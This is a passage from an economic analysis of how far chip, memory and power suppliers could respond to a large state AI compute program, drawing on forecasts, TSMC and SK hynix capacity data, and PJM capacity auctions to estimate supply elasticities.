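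Another essay in the series, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, explained why he thought industry could expand this much. AI chips used less than 10 percent of TSMC's most advanced wafers in 2024, so AI companies had room to grow by taking wafers from phones and other products. He thought this room would run out around 2028, when AI would need as many wafers as TSMC's entire advanced capacity in 2024. By 2030, AI would need four times as many.

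TSMC had roughly doubled in size over the previous five years and would have to grow at least twice as fast. Aschenbrenner estimated that this would take dozens of new fabs at about $20 billion each, and that the total cost, including memory and packaging, could exceed $1 trillion. He considered packaging and memory comparatively easy to expand, since TSMC was already building packaging plants from scratch.

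He based his electricity estimate on natural gas. A 100-gigawatt cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 drilling rigs could complete in less than a year. The power plants would cost around $100 billion. He recognized that turbines would be harder to get than gas, but thought the main obstacles were climate commitments and permits.

These calculations make a reasonable case that the expansion is physically possible, but they do not show that public money would cause it. Aschenbrenner thought the biggest obstacle in chipmaking might be TSMC "not even trying," because the company expected demand for AI chips to grow by only 50 percent a year. That is a good argument for a government to give suppliers more confidence in future demand. But his essay mostly proposes making it easier to build power plants, not a purchase guarantee that might change TSMC's mind.

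Aschenbrenner's predictions about private industry have held up much better than those about Congress. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that by May 2026 the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for a state AGI program. Most of the technology and infrastructure predictions Dubach examined had come true or were on track. Aschenbrenner projected worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion around 2026, and companies have reached nearly twice that without a state program. Some of his deadlines run to 2028, so Congress could still act, but its money would now compete with much more private spending than he expected.

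### Forecasts that start with the factories

Dean's forecast for the AI 2027 scenario starts with chip supply. He expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit production. Capacity for both would double each year, but he reduced the growth to 1.65-fold because each generation of chips is harder to manufacture. Chips would also become 1.35 times as efficient each year, so the world's total AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027.

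Dean does not include a state program outside China, but his figures can be used to estimate the size of one. He expects each new H100-equivalent to cost $15,000 in 2027, so $244 billion would buy 16 million of them, or about 27 percent of that year's production. Because he does not model how a higher price would affect production, adding the program to his forecast would mean that every chip it bought was displaced from another buyer. That result follows from the structure of the model and is not evidence of how suppliers would respond.

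Even without a state buyer, Dean expects smaller owners to get "somewhat crowded out." The share of world computing power held by American owners other than the biggest companies would fall from 18 percent at the end of 2024 to 9 percent at the end of 2027. Their holdings would still grow from about 1.5 million H100-equivalents to 9 million, because the world total would grow so much.

So far, supply has probably grown faster than Dean forecast. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and it reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace holds through December, the total will be a little over 50 million, compared with the 40 million Dean forecast. Spending has exceeded his forecast by even more. He expected $600 billion in 2026, and the actual rate is approaching $1 trillion.

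These gaps are not a reliable basis for estimating a supply elasticity. Buyers spent more and got more compute than Dean expected, but he may have misjudged how fast suppliers were already planning to expand. The data are also too rough. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which is larger than the gap between 40 and 50 million.

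Dean was right about the bottleneck at first. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. But Dean thought wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028, and by the spring of 2026 they were already among the inputs in shortest supply.

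The 12 percent figure matters for displacement because a state order could increase AI chip production even if TSMC made no extra wafers. Phone makers would get fewer wafers, but other AI companies would not necessarily get less compute. A forecast therefore needs to let AI chip production vary and to account for shortages of memory and packaging as well as the supply of wafers.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives the clearest treatment of a state program within a supply-limited forecast. It accompanies a 2026 scenario whose co-authors include Daan Juijn and Alex Petropoulos of the Arq Foundation. The forecasters draw heavily on an earlier projection by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, but assume slower growth, mainly because of a bottleneck in the most advanced lithography machines. They expect global AI compute to grow from 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about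 370 by 2031. They check this figure against the number of machines, which they assume will reach about 700 by 2031. If half of the machines' capacity went to AI, the chips made between 2026 and 2031 could use 390 to 430 gigawatts, so the forecast falls within that limit.

The forecasters also consider an ambitious European policy that raises Europe's share from about 5 percent to 15 percent. The world total stays the same, so the displaced share is 100 percent. The American share falls by about 9 percentage points and China's by about 1.5, with a small loss for other countries. Frederike accepts this reasoning in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* and describes each gigawatt built in Europe as one not built elsewhere.

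Complete displacement is a fair description of the next year or two, and CNAS also calls the current allocation of chips "zero-sum." But Europe 2031 assumes it for a program that would begin in 2026 and open most of its data centers in 2030 and 2031. Its reason is that chipmakers are already running close to maximum capacity, which doesn't show what capacity could be after five years of larger orders. Its own calculation also leaves some lithography capacity unused for AI. More memory and packaging plants might put that capacity to use, so the assumption of complete displacement over that period needs justification.

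### The missing link between money and time

To estimate the displaced share, a forecaster would need to predict total compute with and without the state program. That requires knowing how much faster suppliers would build if offered more money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* comes closest to addressing this question. It estimates that upgrading a fab takes about two years and building a new one takes four to five, including permits and other preparation. As a rough rule, each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds a year to the lead time. A trillion-dollar cluster that would arrive around 2030 on the earlier trend would therefore arrive around 2035.

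Part of the argument is that private investors want to see the returns on one round of spending before they pay for the next. A government could commit to several rounds at once, which is the best reason in these forecasts to think that a state program would add compute. Epoch AI accepts that an "AI Manhattan Project" might shorten lead times, but says there is little evidence on how much time extra money would save. Evidence for the predicted slowdown is also weak so far. Epoch AI found some signs that growth in new computing capacity had slowed since 2024, but they were not statistically significant.

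Forecast errors are also large compared with the effect of a program. Europe 2031 reports that the AI Futures Project predicted in 2025 that AI compute would reach 435 gigawatts by 2030. Its own forecast is 370 gigawatts by 2031. Epoch AI puts the cost of Amazon and Anthropic's data center in New Carlisle at $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts. At that price, an Apollo-sized program would buy less than 8 gigawatts a year. Even if every chip it bought added to the total, four years of the program would add only about half of the 65-gigawatt difference between the two forecasts. How chipmakers changed their investment plans as private orders rose is more direct evidence of how they might respond to a state.

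## How chip supply has responded to the surge in private demand

Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, AI companies have had far more money to spend on chips than suppliers had planned for, and have tried to buy more than the existing factories could make. A state AGI program would affect the chip market in roughly the same way, so the changes in output, prices and waiting times since then are the best available evidence on how suppliers would react to another very large buyer.

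But a state program that started buying in 2027 could take much less wafer capacity from other products than AI chip designers could in 2024 and 2025. AI chips used only a small part of the world's advanced logic wafers in those years, so their designers could still outbid phone and computer makers for more.

The shortage has also moved from one input to another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the worst packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025. Memory became scarcer as the packaging shortage eased, and Epoch AI expected wafers to become a more serious constraint over the next few years. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the leading American designers of AI chips, together spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and about two thirds of the increase went to high-bandwidth memory.

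### Packaging

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures come from analysts and the Taiwanese press. Epoch AI collected estimates for the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The later figures come from a Taiwanese newspaper report, which 许 summarized in October 2026 in *报道：台积电拟上调先进封装价格10%-20%，英伟达、AMD成本承压*.

| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
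| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 (expected) | over 130,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2027 (expected) | over 200,000 | 1.5-fold |

If TSMC meets the 2027 figure, packaging capacity will have grown about 14-fold in four years. Growth should continue in 2028, since TSMC plans to build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years.

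The number of packaged chips will grow more slowly than the number of wafers, because packages are getting bigger and fewer fit on each wafer. TSMC already makes packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and it is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area.

TSMC could expand packaging this quickly partly because the wait for equipment is fairly short. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported in July that it was seven to nine months or more. But equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide up its orders and feared this would delay deliveries.

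Prices have moved much less than capacity. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reported in October that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS packaging prices by up to 20 percent, which the company had not confirmed. According to Epoch AI, packaging made up about 15 percent of spending on AI chip components in late 2025, so a 20 percent rise would add only about 3 percent to component costs.

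It has been unclear whether packaging is still the tightest input. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, called CoWoS packaging "tight but easing" in March 2026, and CNAS repeated the phrase in May. But *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang 2026) reported that TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, had described capacity as much tighter in July. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen 2026) found that CoWoS was still in short supply.

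Both descriptions can be accurate. Chiam and colleagues explain that TSMC matches its packaging capacity to the wafers it expects to have, since any extra packaging lines would sit idle. The lines can therefore be full even when a shortage of wafers limits production. Wei was also answering a question about Intel's competing technology, which gave him a reason to stress how much customers wanted TSMC's.

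Packaging is probably no longer the scarcest input. Its capacity is growing fastest, the wait for its equipment is shortest, and customers can send some of the work to ASE, Amkor or Intel.

Customers' design choices also suggest that memory is scarcer than packaging. SK hynix executives said in October that some buyers wanted to cut their HBM stacks from 12 dies to 8 so that the limited supply of memory would go into more AI chips (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). More chips need more packaging, so a customer that was mainly short of packaging would have little reason to do this.

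A shortage of packaging capacity can still limit an individual company's chip production. CNAS cites reports that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million because of a lack of CoWoS packaging capacity.

### Logic wafers

TSMC met the first part of the surge in wafer demand by using idle capacity. Chipmakers label generations of manufacturing technology in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Most of the main AI chips are moving to the 3-nanometer generation this year. According to CNAS, TSMC used about 70 percent of its 3-nanometer capacity in early 2025. Since late that year, it has run near and sometimes above 100 percent, partly by delaying maintenance. TSMC has also moved some production steps to other factories and converted 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips.

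AI companies also got more wafers by taking capacity that would otherwise have gone to phone chips and ordinary processors. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will use just under 60 percent of 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. That shift would give AI companies about 43 percent more wafers even if TSMC added no capacity. A shift that large could not be repeated, because taking every remaining wafer would then give them only 16 percent more.

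The number of extra chips that AI companies could get at short notice is also limited. In Chiam and colleagues' most extreme case, TSMC makes AI chips from a quarter of the wafers it had planned to use for phones in 2026. That would be enough for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, if buyers could also get the memory and packaging. Phones and processors together use about 40 percent of 3-nanometer output, so the shift would increase the supply of wafers for AI by at most 17 percent.

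Chip designers face the same limit when they choose between their own products. CNAS reports that in March 2026 Nvidia shifted TSMC capacity from H200 chips, whose sale to China was in doubt, to Rubin chips that American companies had already ordered. Even a much slower, older chip may use factory capacity that a new one needs.

The next generation of chips is no easier to get. TSMC expects its annual capacity for 2-nanometer chips to more than double in 2027, but customers have already booked that capacity through 2028. They have also booked all the output of a fourth Arizona fab, which TSMC had not started building as of May. A government that wanted these wafers would have to take over another customer's booking, unless TSMC added even more capacity.

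On an October 15 call, TSMC executives described how the company is expanding 3-nanometer production. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of the call, gives the start dates.

| 3-nanometer fab | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Second Arizona fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Another fab in Tainan, newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| Second Japan fab | 2028 |

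Wei said that TSMC does not normally add capacity to a generation once it has reached its original target. The company is doing so this time because of AI demand, and it has also moved the Arizona date slightly earlier. These decisions are fairly good evidence that a large and lasting increase in demand can lead TSMC to build fabs it would not otherwise have built.

The Tainan fab is due to open 15 to 20 months after it was announced. That is faster than the usual two to four years, perhaps because TSMC had begun preparing before announcing it. Even at this speed, a fab begun in response to a state order in early 2027 would not produce chips until the middle of 2028. Wei said in April that supply would catch up with demand in 2027. A month earlier, Chiam and colleagues had concluded that TSMC would not be able to meet demand fully for another two years, which fits the new fabs' dates better.

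TSMC has mostly rationed its wafers instead of raising prices until demand fell. In November 2025, Wei said that demand was about three times what the company could produce. CNAS cites reports that TSMC turned down Nvidia's and Broadcom's requests for more capacity and reserved some for longtime customers such as Apple, even at lower prices.

TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported in November that Taiwanese chip designers had begun receiving notices of price increases for early 2027. Even a 20 percent increase is small next to a threefold gap between demand and supply. TSMC's behavior therefore resembles the rationing case, in which a state order displaces other customers' orders almost one for one.

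TSMC's total output has also grown much more slowly than AI compute. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported that the company expects its dollar revenue to grow by 44 percent in 2026. Unless average prices have fallen, the increase in physical output must be smaller. AI compute has grown faster because AI companies have taken wafers from other products and gotten faster chips out of each wafer.

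### Memory

Memory makers have let prices rise far more than TSMC has. CNAS found that some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 percent in 2025. The price of NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off, rose by more than 300 percent.

Prices kept climbing in 2026, as SK hynix's results show. The company took in $78.3 billion in the third quarter, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Measured in Korean won, its revenue was 328 percent higher than a year earlier, and 80 percent of it was operating profit, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*.

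Making more memory can explain only a small part of that growth. SK hynix expects the DRAM market to grow around 25 percent in 2027. If its own shipments grew that fast over the past year, its average price must have risen about 3.4-fold, though some of that rise would reflect a shift toward more expensive products such as HBM.

If the elasticity of supply is constant, output is multiplied by the price ratio raised to the power of the elasticity. A 25 percent increase in output after a 3.4-fold increase in price therefore implies an elasticity of about 0.18. The true short-run elasticity for ordinary memory could be lower, because SK hynix had planned some of the extra output before prices rose.

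HBM prices have moved differently because buyers and sellers agree on them in advance. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025) reported that SK Hynix's HBM had been sold out since 2023. Micron, one of its two competitors, estimated that worldwide HBM sales rose from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. In 2026, the price of ordinary DRAM rose so quickly that it became about as profitable as HBM under existing contracts. Chiam and colleagues point out that memory makers therefore lost their main reason to move more wafers into HBM. AI companies would have to offer higher prices for 2027 to get them to do so.

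*HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) reported in July that industry sources thought HBM prices could more than double in 2027. By late October, SK hynix had finished negotiating its HBM prices and volumes for that year, so a state program that began buying in January would arrive after the company had allocated the year's supply.

Factories that switch from ordinary memory to HBM get far fewer gigabytes from each wafer. Chiam and colleagues expect the gap to widen with HBM4, which makers are introducing this year, and again with its successor.

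Chiam and colleagues also calculate that if companies shipped a quarter fewer phones, computers and other consumer devices, the memory freed would equal nearly 80 percent of this year's HBM demand in gigabytes. But HBM requires three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as the memory in those devices, so the same factory capacity would yield only 20 to 27 percent more HBM. They expect device shipments to fall by 10 to 15 percent, which would free much less.

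AI already uses more than half of all DRAM, so it cannot keep growing for much longer by taking memory from other products. If total production rises by 25 percent in a year, AI's supply would grow less than 2.5-fold even if AI received all of it.

American companies also gained some HBM in 2025 because Chinese buyers lost access to it. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new US export controls closed off most of that market. The American designers' share of world supply then jumped. Their growth therefore relied partly on memory displaced from Chinese buyers, which a count of American AI chips would not show.

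Buyers now wait much longer for memory. *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (The Korea Times, October 2025) reported that SK hynix had sold nearly all its output through the end of 2026. A year later, the company said that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, and that customers wanted more than twice as much as it could supply.

SK hynix's claim involves considerable uncertainty because it counts orders that the company is still negotiating. Signed contracts cover a little more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Some customers may also be over-ordering, as many did during the COVID-19 chip shortage. A government with enough money could probably still join those negotiations, but mainly at the expense of companies trying to reserve the same memory.

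*2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reported in August that memory makers had already allocated much of their 2027 supply. SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030, because factories take years to build and each new generation of memory is harder to make. Its executives warned that building more factories would not necessarily increase supply.

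However, SK hynix expects its new M15X fab in Cheongju to reach full production by the end of 2026 and the first fab at its Yongin site to start up in 2027. It plans to build the shells of its later fabs early, then open clean rooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires. A large new order could therefore lead the company to make some memory sooner, since it could equip a finished building instead of waiting for a new one. The effect would probably appear over two or three years, because buyers already want everything SK hynix can make before then.

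### The growth of AI compute

These shortages have slowed the growth of AI compute, but it is still growing very fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The recent rate may be temporarily low, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its Rubin chips by the end of its latest financial quarter in July.

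Better chip design produced about half of the sixfold jump in 2023, in proportional terms. Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's production suggest that the company sold less than three times as many AI chips in the last quarter of 2023 as a year earlier, but their combined computing power grew nearly sixfold because Nvidia had replaced most of its older A100 chips with H100s, which are about three times as fast. The better design might have arrived at around the same time without the boom.

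In a more recent example, Epoch AI found that Broadcom's shipments of the chips it designs with Google rose about 65 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. The total computing power shipped doubled, to two million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were also about 20 percent faster on average. Since the increase happened within three months, Google and Broadcom must have secured the wafers and memory for it long before.

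H100-equivalents may even understate how much more work the chips can do, because they measure only how many simple calculations a chip can perform per second. Running an AI agent also depends on how fast the chip moves data in and out of memory. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Demand has grown faster still, as rental prices show. The rental price of a given chip normally falls as better ones come out. But CNAS, using data from Silicon Data and SemiAnalysis, found that an hour on an H100 cost more in May 2026 than several years earlier. Chiam and colleagues said rents were still rising in March. They asked every specialist cloud company they knew for a small cluster, and none had one available.

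Rental prices may be a better sign of scarcity than the prices of new chips, because the owner of an idle machine, unlike a chip supplier that rations, can usually charge whatever the next renter will pay. But the rental figures come mostly from providers that serve smaller customers, and a hyperscaler with a two-year-old contract may be paying much less.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) compared the world's capacity to run AI models with the demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and found that demand seemed to be growing much faster. Some data center owners have responded by keeping old equipment in use. Meta, for example, said it would extend the planned life of some older data centers because it could not buy new servers quickly enough. This slightly increases the available computing power without requiring new chips, and it is one of the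 few responses that take effect immediately.

### What the boom implies about supply elasticity

Dividing the growth in AI compute by the change in its price is not a reliable way to estimate supply elasticity. The calculation gives around 14 for packaging, where capacity increased 14-fold and prices rose 20 percent, but roughly 0.18 for SK hynix's memory. It would also make the supply of compute look extremely responsive, because H100 rental prices rose over a period in which supply grew many times over.

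The packaging figure greatly exaggerates how responsive supply is to price, because TSMC built capacity for the orders it expected, not in response to a price. It rationed what it had in the meantime, and when sellers ration, price is a poor measure of how badly customers want more. Dividing by the small price change therefore inflates the figure.

Chip sales data have a similar problem. Epoch AI's production estimates cannot measure how output responded to price changes because they assume an H100 price of $25,000 in every quarter from 2022 to 2024, though that assumption is sensible for adding up spending.

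Supply would also have grown without the unexpected demand. Chip designers improve their products every year, and manufacturers had already planned some new capacity before 2022. Measuring an elasticity would require knowing how much computing power suppliers would have sold for AI if the boom had been smaller. Nobody can observe that, and the world has only one chip industry, so there is no other to compare it with.

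The lag between investment and output distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. The factories operating in 2026 mostly reflect decisions made from 2022 to 2024, when suppliers doubted that AI demand would last. The fabs that TSMC and SK hynix are building now will not produce much before 2027 or 2028. Four years of data therefore include the full effect of the suppliers' early caution but only part of their later expansion.

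The boom can still help narrow the range of plausible supply responses. Over one year, almost all extra supply has to come from existing factories. Even in an extreme case, TSMC could allocate at most about 17 percent more 3-nanometer wafers to AI chips. Memory makers could provide perhaps 20 to 27 percent more HBM if they sharply cut supply to consumer devices. Both would need strong reasons to break arrangements with other customers. AI chips need both wafers and memory, so the smaller increase limits how many more can be made.

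A reasonable range for the one-year supply elasticity of AI compute is therefore 0.1 to 0.3. If chip prices rose by half, suppliers would provide about 4 to 13 percent more than they had planned. An extra 13 percent is about seven weeks of growth at the recent rate.

Compute supply can respond somewhat more to its own price than memory supply does, because memory is only a small part of the cost of a data center. The upper end of the range makes some allowance for this. But manufacturers can't build a clean room within a few months at any price, and SK hynix has already promised or is negotiating to sell nearly everything it will make.

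Over four years, suppliers can also build fabs, and the industry has shown that packaging capacity can grow many times over in that time. TSMC has added 3-nanometer fabs that it would not ordinarily have built, and SK hynix will have buildings that it can equip sooner if demand is higher than expected.

On the other hand, the industry is already trying to expand very quickly. TSMC's finance chief said in October that the supply of chipmaking equipment was tight, so a company that built even more fabs might have to wait longer for machines or buy ones that would otherwise have gone to a competitor. If SK hynix is right that the shortage will last until 2030, several years of extraordinarily high prices will not have been enough for memory production to catch up with demand.

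A price elasticity of supply between 0.5 and 1.5 seems reasonable over four years. If the price were 50 percent higher and suppliers expected it to stay there, they would eventually produce 22 to 84 percent more than they otherwise would. If AI compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, that increase would equal roughly three to eight months of growth.

The table combines these ranges with the two demand elasticities from earlier examples: 1 for labs with fixed budgets and 0.3 for labs afraid of falling behind.

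| Time for suppliers to respond | Supply elasticity | Net new share if demand elasticity is 1 | Net new share if demand elasticity is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.1–0.3 | 9–23% | 25–50% |
| Four years | 0.5–1.5 | 33–60% | 63–83% |

These rough judgments assume that prices allocate supply. If TSMC instead holds its price and rations wafers, nearly all of a state's first-year purchase could displace purchases by other AI buyers, except for any wafers TSMC shifts from phone chips. The four-year range also assumes that suppliers believe the demand will last. If the state's order looked temporary to them, the result could easily fall below that range.

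The elasticity of 2 used in earlier examples for a responsive market now looks too high for a program starting in 2027. It might have been realistic in 2022, when AI used a small part of the world's advanced wafers and memory makers were about to cut investment for lack of customers. A large, long-term state order placed at that time would have added more compute, at much lower prices, than one that joins the queue today.

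## How power supply has responded to data center demand

Electricity suppliers have faced a similar surge in demand. The most detailed record of how they responded comes from PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States. PJM runs the wholesale power market for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., and its territory includes northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. Between its auctions for 2024/25 and 2028/29, the price PJM pays for power plant capacity rose 11-fold, while the generating capacity in its territory grew by about 1 percent.

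### PJM's capacity auctions

A power plant in PJM can sell electricity hour by hour. It can also sell capacity, a promise to be available when the grid needs it during a particular year. PJM forecasts that year's peak demand and adds a reserve margin large enough that supply should fall short on only about one day in ten years. Plant owners then submit offers. PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity, and pays all the sellers roughly the price of the most expensive offer it accepts. Electricity retailers pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

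Because old plants receive the same price as new ones, a small increase in demand can cost customers a great deal when supply is tight. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results below. Each delivery year begins in June.

| Delivery year | Auction held | Price per megawatt per day | Total cost | Reserve margin obtained | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | December 2022 | $29 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
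| 2025/26 | July 2024 | $270 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $329 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $333 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | $325 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

Data centers caused only part of the jump in 2024. PJM also changed how it discounts plants' capacity for breakdowns and bad weather that year, and it brought most of Virginia's demand into the auction. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission blames rapid demand growth, plant retirements and slow construction.

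Prices would have risen further without a cap. After the 2024 auction, Pennsylvania's governor complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets. The resulting settlement led to a cap that now covers four auctions, including one planned for December 9 to 15, 2026. Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard* reports that when PJM simulated July's auction without the cap, the price reached about $555 and the total cost was $13.3 billion higher.

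Removing the price cap in PJM's July auction would have added little supply to that auction. Owners offered 139,595 megawatts and PJM accepted 138,318, so a higher price could have brought in at most 1,277 megawatts more, less than a fifth of the 6,831 megawatts by which PJM missed its target. Analysts at the bank BNP Paribas estimate that a new gas plant costs around $3,000 per kilowatt, so $13.3 billion would pay for more than 4,000 megawatts of new gas capacity. PJM warns that a cap can discourage investment, and some owners may not have made an offer because of it, so a higher price might have a larger effect over several auctions.

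### Why high prices brought so few new plants

New and upgraded plants supplied 2,669 megawatts in the July 2025 auction, which PJM (2025) took as evidence that supply was responding to the previous year's high price. But the figure fell to 774 megawatts in December and 525 megawatts in July 2026, although the price stayed at the cap.

PJM obtained 3,733 megawatts more capacity in July than in December, mostly from existing plants. According to Power Magazine, PJM raised its ratings of gas units by about 2,800 megawatts, partly because they had performed better in recent winters. Owners had also converted about 2,000 megawatts of coal plants to gas, but coal capacity fell by more than that.

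Supply has responded weakly partly because each auction sets the price for only one year. At July's price, a megawatt of capacity earns $118,625 a year, or about 4 percent of the $3 million it costs to build. A developer also earns money from selling electricity, but has to guess both prices over decades. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026) notes that PJM concluded in May that one-year commitments cannot secure enough supply. In Howland (2026), *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, Aurora Energy analyst Julia Hoos concluded from July's results that the system "doesn't work to bring online new capacity."

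Supply elasticity over the next few years is higher than the near-zero figure implied by an 11-fold price increase that adds 1 percent to generation. Capacity payments are only part of a plant's income, so its total income rose by much less than 11-fold. Capacity prices also jumped only in mid-2024, so most plants that developers decided to build in response could not be running yet. Still, the auctions show that a government that simply bid up the price of power would mainly enrich the owners of existing plants for several years.

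### What other customers pay

PJM's independent market monitor estimates that capacity in July's auction would have cost $6.3 billion less without data centers, out of a total of $16.4 billion. Its estimate for the last four auctions combined is $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

Much of this money pays for capacity to serve data centers that do not exist yet. Utility Dive reported that, for the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centers, including $6.2 billion for ones that companies had not built but might complete by 2027/28. PJM has to buy capacity in advance, so it depends on utilities to predict which projects will go ahead. A developer may approach several utilities about a single data center, and more than one may include it in a forecast.

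*Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) disagrees with the monitor about the main cause of higher bills. The three rebuilt PJM's planning model and estimate that its errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their estimate and the monitor's can both be roughly right, because when supply is nearly fixed, either a few thousand megawatts of extra demand or a planning error of the same size will raise the price for everyone.

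A government data center would affect other customers much as a private one would. Households do not cut their electricity use much when capacity prices rise, so at first they would mostly pay more and have a less reliable grid. The displaced share of the government's purchase would therefore be hard to see until a very cold or hot day, when PJM might not have enough reserves. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for Pennsylvania's regulator whose worst case has shortfalls on more than 13 days a year.

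### Turbines, transformers and connections

Even when power prices rise, developers cannot complete new gas plants until they get turbines. In January 2026, GE Vernova reported that customers had ordered or reserved 83 gigawatts of gas turbines, about four years of output at the 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach by mid-2026. It planned to reach 24 gigawatts a year by 2028. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries said in September 2025 that it would double its turbine production capacity over two years.

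These expansions are large for an industry that lost heavily when an earlier boom in gas plants ended in the early 2000s, but they are much slower than TSMC's expansion of chip packaging. Construction costs have also risen sharply. NextEra Energy's chief executive said in 2025 that building a gas plant cost $2,400 per kilowatt, up from $785 in 2022. BNP Paribas put the figure at $3,000 in July 2026, which suggests that costs have kept rising.

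Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity as it moves between power plants, transmission lines and data centers, are also scarce. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that the United States would have 30 percent fewer power transformers that year than it needed. Prices had risen 77 percent since 2019, and buyers were waiting about two and a half years for delivery. Hitachi Energy is building a $457 million transformer factory in Virginia, which it plans to open in 2028.

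A finished plant also needs permission to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years to go from requesting a connection to operating, up from less than two years in 2008. Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, said in 2024 that the largest new data centers might wait up to seven years to connect.

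Howland (2026) reported in November, in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, that PJM had proposed shortening the process by studying new plants and large customers together in a single one-year review. PJM's latest round of applications included 811 power projects totaling about 220 gigawatts, more than all the generation now in its territory. But developers often withdraw, and July's auction included only 525 megawatts of new capacity, so the volume of applications is a poor guide to supply in the next few years.

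### New supply that AI companies have paid for

Companies that cannot wait for the grid have installed their own generators. xAI used gas turbines to run its Colossus data center in Memphis before it had enough grid power. Those turbines would almost certainly not have been installed without AI demand. Other projects are still only contracts. In October 2025, the power company VoltaGrid agreed to supply Oracle with 2.3 gigawatts from gas-fueled engines. Engines and small turbines usually cost more to run than a large plant, but buyers can get them sooner, and they do not use up the scarcest large turbines.

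Nuclear restarts could also add supply. Microsoft signed a 20-year contract in 2024 for the output of an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner, Constellation, had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Constellation plans to restart it in 2027. Google signed a similar contract in 2025 for the 615-megawatt Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, with a restart planned for 2029. Neither owner would likely have paid for a restart without a large customer. The restart of the Palisades reactor in Michigan relies instead on a federal loan and contracts with rural power cooperatives, which predate much of the AI boom.

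Contracts with plants that are already running add far less power. Amazon agreed in 2025 to buy up to 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which would have kept running anyway. Other customers will have to replace that power, so nearly all of it is displaced. Meta's contract for the Clinton plant in Illinois begins in 2027, when the plant's state subsidy ends. The contract may preserve some supply, since Constellation had threatened to close Clinton before winning the subsidy, but only about 30 of the plant's 1,121 megawatts will be new.

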